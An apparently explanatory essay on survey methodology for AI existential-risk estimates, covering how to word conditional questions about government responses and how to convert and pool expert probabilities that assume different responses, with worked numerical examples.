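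When a question names a policy, everything else should stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study that asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, then repeated the question under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities. Because the outcome stayed the same, the change in the estimate must come from the assumed capabilities.

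McCaslin and colleagues also tried the full set of questions in public, on Metaculus. They invited people to forecast AI-caused extinction by 2100 and four events that had proved informative about it. For each event, people could then forecast extinction again, supposing that the event did or didn't happen.

### When effort is part of the outcome

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

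The research question asks for a comparison, although it sounds like a question about risk. In his notes, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrived. The answer is roughly the amount of risk that such an effort would remove. An optimist who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the effort would remove all of it should answer 5%, and so should a fatalist who puts the risk at 95% and thinks the effort would only reduce it to 90%. Bensinger asked both questions partly because he expected some people to see a serious risk even in the world with the huge effort.

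Respondents' comments show that they had to make many other assumptions. One answered 15% to the research question, assuming that the researchers would hand over a blueprint that the AI's builders might ignore, but wrote that the answer would be about 30% if the researchers helped build the system. A second was unsure whether failing to apply the research counted as not doing enough of it, and decided that it did. A third excluded work on deployment, which they considered very important, and answered 20% and 50% to the two questions. A fourth imagined research that was "much better" than today's but not ideal.

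Bensinger wanted respondents to imagine the effort as imposed from outside. In his notes, he asked them to assume that the technology behind it caused no other changes to the world. Two respondents found this hard to imagine. One reasoned that a civilisation willing to do so much research first must also be willing to sacrifice competitiveness, which would remove most of the risk. The other expected such a world to put far more effort into governance and ethics, and didn't know how to handle that confounder.

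Sam Clarke and two colleagues imposed a simpler condition in an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which drew 75 responses. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, then for the probability if longtermists and people with similar views did no further work on AI safety and governance but nothing else important changed. The median rose from 10% to 25%, and the mean from 23% to 32%. Rohin Shah excluded the same work in his estimates.

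The two surveys differed in their respondents and answer format as well as their wording, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect of wording. Clarke's first question covered every kind of AI catastrophe, including misuse, yet its median was a third of the median for Bensinger's narrower second question. Staff of Bensinger's institute, whose estimates were unusually high, made up about 19% of the people who named an employer in his survey and 2% in Clarke's. Clarke's team also offered a list of possible answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

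### Repairing a vague question

Here is a question that many people might reasonably ask:

*How likely is an AI catastrophe if governments take the danger seriously?*

If the only stated condition is that governments act, a respondent has to guess which governments, what they must do and by when, and whether existing laws count. She must also decide whether their action is evidence of how great the danger is. The wording needs to include a size and a date for "catastrophe" too.

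To repair the question, the designer should first define one outcome and one response. In this example, respondents answer in January 2027.

- An *AI catastrophe* means that, between 1 January 2031 and 31 December 2050, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.
- The *licensing rule* means that, on 31 December 2030, the United States and China each have a law in force that forbids developers to start a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations without approval from an independent public body. Laws adopted before the survey count if they meet this definition. Bills, voluntary agreements and laws that have not yet taken effect don't.

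The designer can then ask for any of the quantities defined earlier:

1. *Best guess.* What is the probability of an AI catastrophe? Allow for anything that governments, developers or the public may do about the danger, including nothing.
2. *Business as usual.* Suppose that from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2050 no government adopts, repeals or delays a law on AI. Laws adopted earlier take effect on schedule. Developers keep their current safety practices and spend the same share of their budgets on safety. Assume that none of this tells you how dangerous AI is. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe?
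3. *Chance of the response.* What is the probability that the licensing rule is in force on 31 December 2030?
4. *Learning of the response.* Suppose it is 1 January 2031 and all you have learned since today is that the licensing rule is in force. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe? Allow for anything the rule's adoption tells you about the danger.
5. *Learning that it did not come.* Answer question 4 again, supposing you have learned that the licensing rule is not in force. Governments may have adopted other measures.
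6. *Imposing the response.* Suppose both countries adopt the licensing rule by the deadline as part of a trade deal, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Everything else is as you would otherwise expect. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe? Then answer again, supposing that a trade dispute prevents them from adopting it.

The period for the catastrophe starts after the deadline for the response. Otherwise, a catastrophe in 2029 could cause governments to adopt the rule, and answers to question 4 would mix the rule's effects with its causes. The risk before 2031 needs a separate question.

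Question 4 is deliberately worded so that respondents treat the response as evidence about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a forecast of this kind, about a repeat of a trial that measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters thought a fivefold improvement would be associated with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Such a result would show that the models were more dangerous than people had thought, although the trial itself wouldn't cause any outbreaks. A minister who wants to know what a rule would achieve needs question 6 instead.

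Without the licensing rule, governments might still have banned large training runs or adopted weaker rules, so question 5 doesn't give the risk if nobody acts. Question 2 covers the risk without any new response.

Each condition should contain only one event. If the condition is that AI kills many people and governments fail to respond, its opposite includes both a world where nobody dies and one where many die but governments respond well. These worlds may have very different risks, so a single probability for both would be hard to interpret.

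### What the extra detail costs

Defining the societal response precisely makes respondents more likely to imagine the same one, but it may be one that nobody expects. For example, Question 2 describes 24 years without a new law on AI, and the licensing rule requires the United States and China to adopt similar laws within four years. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* kept its mitigation scenario short, partly to avoid swaying answers with exact figures.

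Vivid detail can also make a response seem more likely. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high on average. Question 3 should therefore define the licensing rule without describing the accident that led to it.

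The answer format can have an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events and their odds. A survey designer comparing two wordings should therefore keep the examples and answer options the same.

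People probably give less reliable answers when the condition is rare. They have to imagine both the response and its cause, and the condition will probably never come true, so nobody will score the forecast. Mistakes are also hard to spot. If a respondent gives a response a 3% chance, changing her estimate of the risk given that response from 0% to 100% would raise her implied overall risk by only three points. Even simpler suppositions can confuse people. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding or half the research effort, more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The full set works best for responses that are neither very unlikely nor nearly certain.

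The number of questions also grows quickly. To cover five responses, a designer needs 16 numbers from each person. One is the overall risk, and the other 15 are the probability of each response and the risk with and without it. The designer can reduce the total to 11 by using the other answers to calculate the risk without each response, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did, but then loses one way to check whether the answers are consistent. The AI Impacts team keeps its surveys manageable by giving most questions to only some respondents.

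The wording can also affect who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading it. He objected that many questions were framed from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. A long list of possible regulations might deter other people, so researchers should record how many quit at each question.

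For a survey of thousands, a sensible compromise is to ask everyone question 1 and also ask a random subset questions 3 to 5. Question 6 is better suited to a small panel that has time to discuss what else would stay the same.

### Checking the answers

Suppose a respondent gives the licensing rule a 30% chance and puts the risk at 4% with it and 12% without it. These answers imply an overall risk of 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 12%, or 9.6%. If she answered 15% to question 1, at least one of her answers must be wrong, because the overall risk can't be higher than both the risk with the rule and the risk without it. An answer of 6% would be consistent with those two risks only if she gave the rule a 75% chance.

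Software can show the respondent the implied total and let her decide which number to change. This is better than correcting or deleting her answers, since the mismatch may show that she read question 1 as assuming business as usual. Inconsistent answers aren't rare among experts. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, although an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

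The check should allow for rounding. A difference of one percentage point is small for someone whose estimate is near 10% but very large for someone near 0.1%, so the software should also compare ratios. It shouldn't apply the check to question 6, because imposed probabilities don't have to average to the overall risk.

Respondents should also explain in a sentence or two how they assumed society would respond. In Bensinger's survey, the comments showed that similar estimates rested on different assumptions. But people with high estimates commented more often, so optional comments may overrepresent their assumptions. Researchers could instead require an explanation from a random subset of respondents.

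### Testing the wording

Before running a survey, researchers should ask a few people to explain each question in their own words and describe the world they imagined. Grace and her team tested their new questions this way, in interviews with AI researchers and students. Asking colleagues whether a draft seems clear is less effective. Several people reviewed Bensinger's wording, but one respondent still found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing, because it could describe either a destroyed world or a great future that might have been far better. After Bensinger published the results, a reader asked whether the phrase could cover losing 0.1% of an enormously valuable future. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10%, whereas Toby Ord counts a loss as existential only if most of humanity's potential is gone. Bensinger agreed that he should probably have given a number.

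The next step is to test different wordings on randomly assigned groups. Grace and colleagues did this with their extinction questions. The mean answer was 3.2 points higher when the question asked about "human inability to control" AI than when it asked about "future AI advances". That gap is about 2.7 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, adding an example to their definition of AI safety research made no significant difference to how strongly people wanted to prioritise it.

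Neither test changed the assumed response. The Harvard survey had no group that answered without the added sentence, and the Delphi study gave both scenarios to the same experts. Kauk used a single prompt and suggests varying the wording in later work. Such a test would cost little to run with language models, but Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect published surveys, so they may not show how people would read a new question.

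A direct test would give one group the existing AI Impacts question, a second group the same question with an instruction to include every possible response, and a third group a business-as-usual version. Individual answers to the existing question have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so researchers would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two means, and about 2,100 per group for a two-point difference. The 2024 round, with 1,580 respondents, was big enough to test for a five-point difference this way but not a two-point one.

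This test could also show roughly how people read the existing question. If the mean were 18% with the best-guess instruction, 26% for business as usual and 20% for the existing wording, about a quarter of respondents would seem to have assumed business as usual. That estimate depends on people using only these two readings, and on more worried respondents not favouring either one. Even then, with 330 people per group, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly two-thirds. A much cheaper method is to follow the existing question with one about what respondents assumed society would do. Some may not remember or may never have thought about it, so the options should include "I didn't consider this".

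## How to combine estimates that assume different responses

Better questions can't improve the estimates that people have already published. Anyone who wants one figure from those estimates has to pool them, usually by taking an average.

Suppose Expert A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% under business as usual, Expert B puts it at 5% all things considered, and Expert C puts it at 4% given a strong response. Their average, 9.7%, combines answers to three different questions, so it isn't the group's estimate of the risk under business as usual, all things considered, or given a strong response.

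A May 2020 copy of Aird's database of existential-risk estimates averages eight estimates of the total risk and gives a mean of 18.2% per century. The estimates covered different periods, so the copy first converts them all to risk per century. For example, John Leslie's figure of at least 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century, assuming the risk is the same every year. The copy doesn't make a similar adjustment for society's response. Ord's one in six is among the eight, and if he had published his business-as-usual figure of one in three instead, the mean would have been 20.2%, with no change in his beliefs.

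### Converting to a common assumption

To turn A's and C's figures into best guesses, we need two more numbers: the chance of a response, r, and the fraction of the risk that remains after one, k. A business-as-usual estimate a then becomes

a × (1 − r + rk)

Dividing an estimate that assumes a response by k, the fraction of the risk that remains after a response, gives the risk without one. If a response has a 50% chance and k is 0.4, the risk without a response is multiplied by 0.7 on average (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4). A's 20% assumes no response, so it becomes 20% × 0.7, or 14%. C's 4% assumes a response, so the risk without one is 4% / 0.4, or 10%, and C's best guess is 10% × 0.7, or 7%. B's 5% is already a best guess, so it stays the same.

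| | As published | 10% chance of response | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 18.8% | 14% | 9.2% |
| Expert B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expert C | 4% | 9.4% | 7% | 4.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 6.3% |

C looked like the least worried of the three experts, but after conversion C is more worried than B unless the chance of a response is above 83%. None of the experts estimated that chance, so whoever converts the estimates has to choose a value, which partly determines whether B or C ranks as more optimistic.

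The calculation makes several strong assumptions. It uses one value of k for everybody and allows only two futures, business as usual and the strong response C had in mind. It also assumes that a response is equally likely however dangerous AI is, which made the total two points too high in the two-world model. Finally, it assigns A and C a view about governments that they may not hold. If A privately thinks a response is nearly certain, A's best guess is closer to 8% than to 14%.

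The mean can also look steadier than it is. With a 50% chance of a response, lowering k from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the mean only from 9.2% to 9.7%, because a more effective response lowers A's best guess (from 18% to 12%) and raises C's (from 4.5% to 12%), and these changes mostly cancel out. But if r ranges from 10% to 90% and k from 0.2 to 0.8, the mean ranges from 5.4% to 13.9%.

Some people have published two estimates that assume different responses, and the ratio between them suggests how much to adjust other estimates. Ord's best guess is half his business-as-usual estimate. Rohin Shah's overall estimate was half his estimate assuming no work by longtermists, and later three-fifths of it. In Sam Clarke's survey, the ratio was 0.4 for the medians and about 0.7 for the means. Multiplying a business-as-usual estimate by 0.4 to 0.7 therefore seems a reasonable start. The right factor could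 well be lower, since Shah and Clarke removed only the work of longtermists and people with similar views.

Converting an estimate like C's is much less reliable, because it requires dividing by k, which may be small. In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations left roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of the risk. Ord thinks a serious effort could remove nearly all of it. If k is 0.1, C's 4% implies a 40% risk without a response, and I doubt many people who say 4% would agree with that.

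### Averaging the totals or averaging the parts

Some experts estimate the chance of a response and the risk both with and without it. Even then, the pooled estimate depends on whether we average their numbers before or after calculating the overall risk. Two invented experts, Nora and Omar, illustrate this.

| | Chance of response | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
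| Nora | 90% | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Omar | 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Average | 55% | 6% | 30% | 11.9% |

The overall risk in the bottom row should be 16.8%, not 11.9%, given a 55% chance of a response and a risk of 6% with a response and 30% without one.

The difference comes mostly from Nora's 40%. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that society fails to respond, so that figure adds just four points to her own total. Averaging the parts takes her alarming 40% and applies it to a failure that now has a 45% chance, most of which comes from Omar. In general, if d is the number of percentage points by which an expert thinks a response cuts the risk, the gap between the two methods is

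average of (r × d) − (average r) × (average d)

For Nora and Omar, the gap is 18.1 − 13.2, or 4.9 points. The gap disappears if everyone agrees on r or on d. If the people who expect a response are the ones who think it would do little, the gap is negative, meaning that averaging the parts gives the lower total.

McCaslin and colleagues published averages that show the same problem in real data. They asked superforecasters about AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030. The average chance of this was 16%, and the average relative risk of extinction was 13. No one could consistently hold both views, because 0.16 × 13 is about 2, which means the scenario would account for twice the total risk of extinction. Software had checked each forecaster's answers for this mistake. The averages were still inconsistent because one forecaster gave the scenario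 a 0.5% chance and a hundredfold increase in risk, which is consistent on its own. The other seven thought the scenario much likelier and, on average, didn't change their estimates of extinction risk.

Averaging the totals makes sense when each expert has thought about the whole problem and we want to keep each person's beliefs together. Averaging the parts makes more sense when people know about different things. If AI researchers estimate the risks and political scientists estimate the chance of a response, nobody has a total to average. But it would then be better to take each number from the group that knows about it than to average everyone's answers. Both groups also need to have the same response in mind.

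It is also possible to keep each expert's beliefs together and still publish the parts. To do this, weight each expert's risk by the chance they gave to that case. The pooled risk with a response is then (0.9 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%)/1.1, or 3.5%, and the risk without one is (0.1 × 40% + 0.8 × 20%)/0.9, or 22.2%. With a 55% chance of a response, these do give 11.9%. The weights are sensible because if a response comes, Nora, who expected it, starts to look like the better guide. If somebody imposed the response from outside, its arrival would be no evidence for either of them, and the plain averages of 6% and 30% would be more suitable. (This assumes that neither expert's own figures would change if the response were imposed.)

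Keeping each expert's beliefs together when averaging can link danger to response even if no expert does. Suppose Nora gives a 10% chance of alignment being hard and Omar gives 50%, and both think a response is equally likely whether or not alignment is hard. In their averaged beliefs, alignment has a 30% chance of being hard, but only 17% if there is a response and 46% if there isn't. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) describes a 2014 proof that naive pooling can't be relied on to preserve an independence that all the experts accept. It also describes a two-stage alternative that settles the experts' views on what influences what before pooling the numbers.

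No method avoids every problem of this kind. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) proves that pooling each conditional probability separately conflicts with other reasonable requirements, as does preserving every structure the experts agree on. It recommends the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each complete case and rescales the results to total 100%. This preserves any independence the experts agree on, but it gives an overall risk of 14.3% when applied to Nora's and Omar's four cases (catastrophe or not, with or without a response) and 10.4% when applied directly to their totals. The ordinary average gives 11.9% both ways.

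### Answers that are missing or don't fit together

Statisticians have worked on a more general version of this problem, in which experts contradict themselves or answer only some of the questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with two events, p and q, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Alice gives p a 75% chance and q 20%. Bob gives p 60% and gives 40% to both happening. Chris gives zero to q and to both. Each person's estimates are consistent, but the averages (about 67% for p, 10% for q and 20% for both) are not, because they make both events together more likely than q.

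Their remedy comes from earlier work by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi. It makes the stated forecasts consistent while changing them as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes. In the example, q and the combination of p and q both end up at 15%. When the experts are each consistent and all answer the same questions, the method gives the ordinary average. Osherson and Vardi found that it improved accuracy on real forecasts, and the team's 2008 paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, reports gains that compare well with those of rival methods.

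This does little for Experts A, B and C, because their figures don't contradict one another. The overall risk can be 5%, with 4% after a response and 20% without one, if the chance of a response is 94%. A method that finds the nearest consistent set of numbers would therefore leave all three unchanged. B's 5% would become the group's best guess because only B gave one, and the group would appear nearly certain of a response that nobody had forecast.

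*Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) points out another flaw. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%, while Benito gives the first two 20% and 60% and doesn't mention the third. His numbers imply 20% for the third, so stating it shouldn't change the result. But the pooled chance of the third outcome is 15% if he states it and 12.5% if he doesn't. The post proposes replacing each incomplete set of estimates with every complete set that fits it. In its worked example, this amounts to filling each gap with the midpoint of the possible values.

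The first half of that idea is useful for AI estimates, but the midpoints aren't. C's 4% assumes a response, so it is compatible with almost any best guess from 4% to 100%, since C might think a response very unlikely and catastrophe otherwise certain. The midpoint of that range is 52%, which is an implausible best guess to attribute to someone who said 4%. Somebody has to narrow the range by judging how likely and how effective a response would be.

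Later methods give some experts more weight. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* favours more credible forecasters, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* weights people by how consistent their related answers are. Most public figures have given only one number for AI risk, so there is no related answer to check it against.

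The type of average can matter more than any of this. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows that two closely related ways of measuring the distance between forecasts lead to different averages when everyone answers the same question. One leads to the ordinary mean, and the other to the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to estimates near 0% or 100%. For the converted figures of 14%, 5% and 7%, the ordinary mean is 8.7% and the geometric mean of the odds is 8.0%. But for the final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% among sceptics and 20% in the concerned group, the two averages are about 10% and 1.7%.

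Hess and Levine prove that the ordinary mean, weighted by experience, is the best estimate if each expert has watched separate trials and reports how often the event happened, but nobody has watched any trials of AI catastrophe. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* suggests that a small group of well-informed experts may call for a different method from a large, moderately informed crowd. Neither average is clearly right for AI risk, so it is worth reporting both whenever they are far apart.

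### What to do with a mixed collection

The best option is to ask the experts what they meant. A short email can settle whether a figure was a best guess, and most of the published figures without a stated assumption come from people who still give interviews. But an expert may now give a different number. Paul Christiano, whose 2019 estimate is in Aird's database, said that his figures were made up and that he would give different ones if asked again. So it helps to ask separately what the old figure assumed and what the person thinks now.

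If the experts don't reply, the safest choice is to keep a separate pool for each assumption. This needs no guesses about r or k, but the pools may be tiny, and readers will be tempted to subtract one pool's estimate from another's. If A is alone in the business-as-usual pool and C is alone in the strong-response pool, the 16-point gap doesn't show that a response would remove 16 points of risk, because A may just be more worried than C.

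Converting the estimates puts them on the same scale, but it also adds the converter's own opinions about governments. Conversion is easiest to defend for business-as-usual estimates, and only when the converter shows the range.

The last option is to discard figures that can't be classified. Aird rightly left out a number from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, because it wasn't meant as an estimate. Discarding every figure with no stated assumption would be more drastic, since it would remove those from Hinton, Amodei and most of the large surveys. It could also bias the result if people who explain their assumptions tend to be more or less worried than people who don't.

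### A procedure for a dozen estimates

Someone with a dozen published estimates could combine these options as follows.

1. Decide which quantity you need before doing any arithmetic. For a general forecast it is the best guess, and for a decision about a policy it is the risk with and without that policy.
2. Copy out each estimate in the expert's own words, with its date, outcome and time limit. Set aside any that describe a different outcome. James Fodor's 0.05% in Aird's database, for instance, covers only one path to an AI catastrophe.
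3. Keep one estimate per person, and note who was reacting to whom. Fodor was replying directly to Ord, and Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures, so a dozen estimates may contain much less than a dozen people's worth of evidence.
4. Sort the estimates by what they assume about response. Where the expert didn't say, write down how likely you think each reading is, before you see how it affects the result.
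5. Email the experts whose meaning is unclear.
6. Publish a separate average for each assumption.
7. If you still need a single figure, convert what you can and give a range.

Here is an invented collection that has reached step 6.

| Stated assumption | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% | 7.5% |
| Business as usual | 10%, 20%, 36% | 22% |
| Strong response | 4% | 4% |
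| None stated | 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% | 15% |

The average of all twelve estimates is 13.3%. Step 7 leaves out the strong-response estimate, which is too hard to convert, and multiplies the business-as-usual estimates by 0.55, the middle of the range from 0.4 to 0.7. If you think each unclear estimate has a 70% chance of being a best guess and a 30% chance of being business as usual, an unclear 20% counts as 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 11%, or 17.3%. On these assumptions, the combined best guess for the remaining eleven estimates is 10.7%.

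Calculating the extremes too shows how much the result depends on what people meant. If all four unclear figures were business-as-usual estimates and the right factor is 0.4, the combined figure is 7.3%. If all four were best guesses and the factor is 0.7, it is 12.4%. The result is therefore 10.7%, with a range of 7.3% to 12.4% from interpretation alone, and the plain average of 13.3% lies outside that range. The experts' own estimates differ by much more than this, so they should appear next to the range.

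With a larger collection, a computer can pick a reading for each unclear estimate at random, using the chances from step 4. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the combined figure varies. Each run should draw one conversion factor and apply it to every expert. If the program drew a new factor for each expert, the high and low values would largely cancel out, and the range would be too narrow. Readings that are likely to be right or wrong together should also share a draw, such as those for four figures from interviewers who all asked the same vague question.
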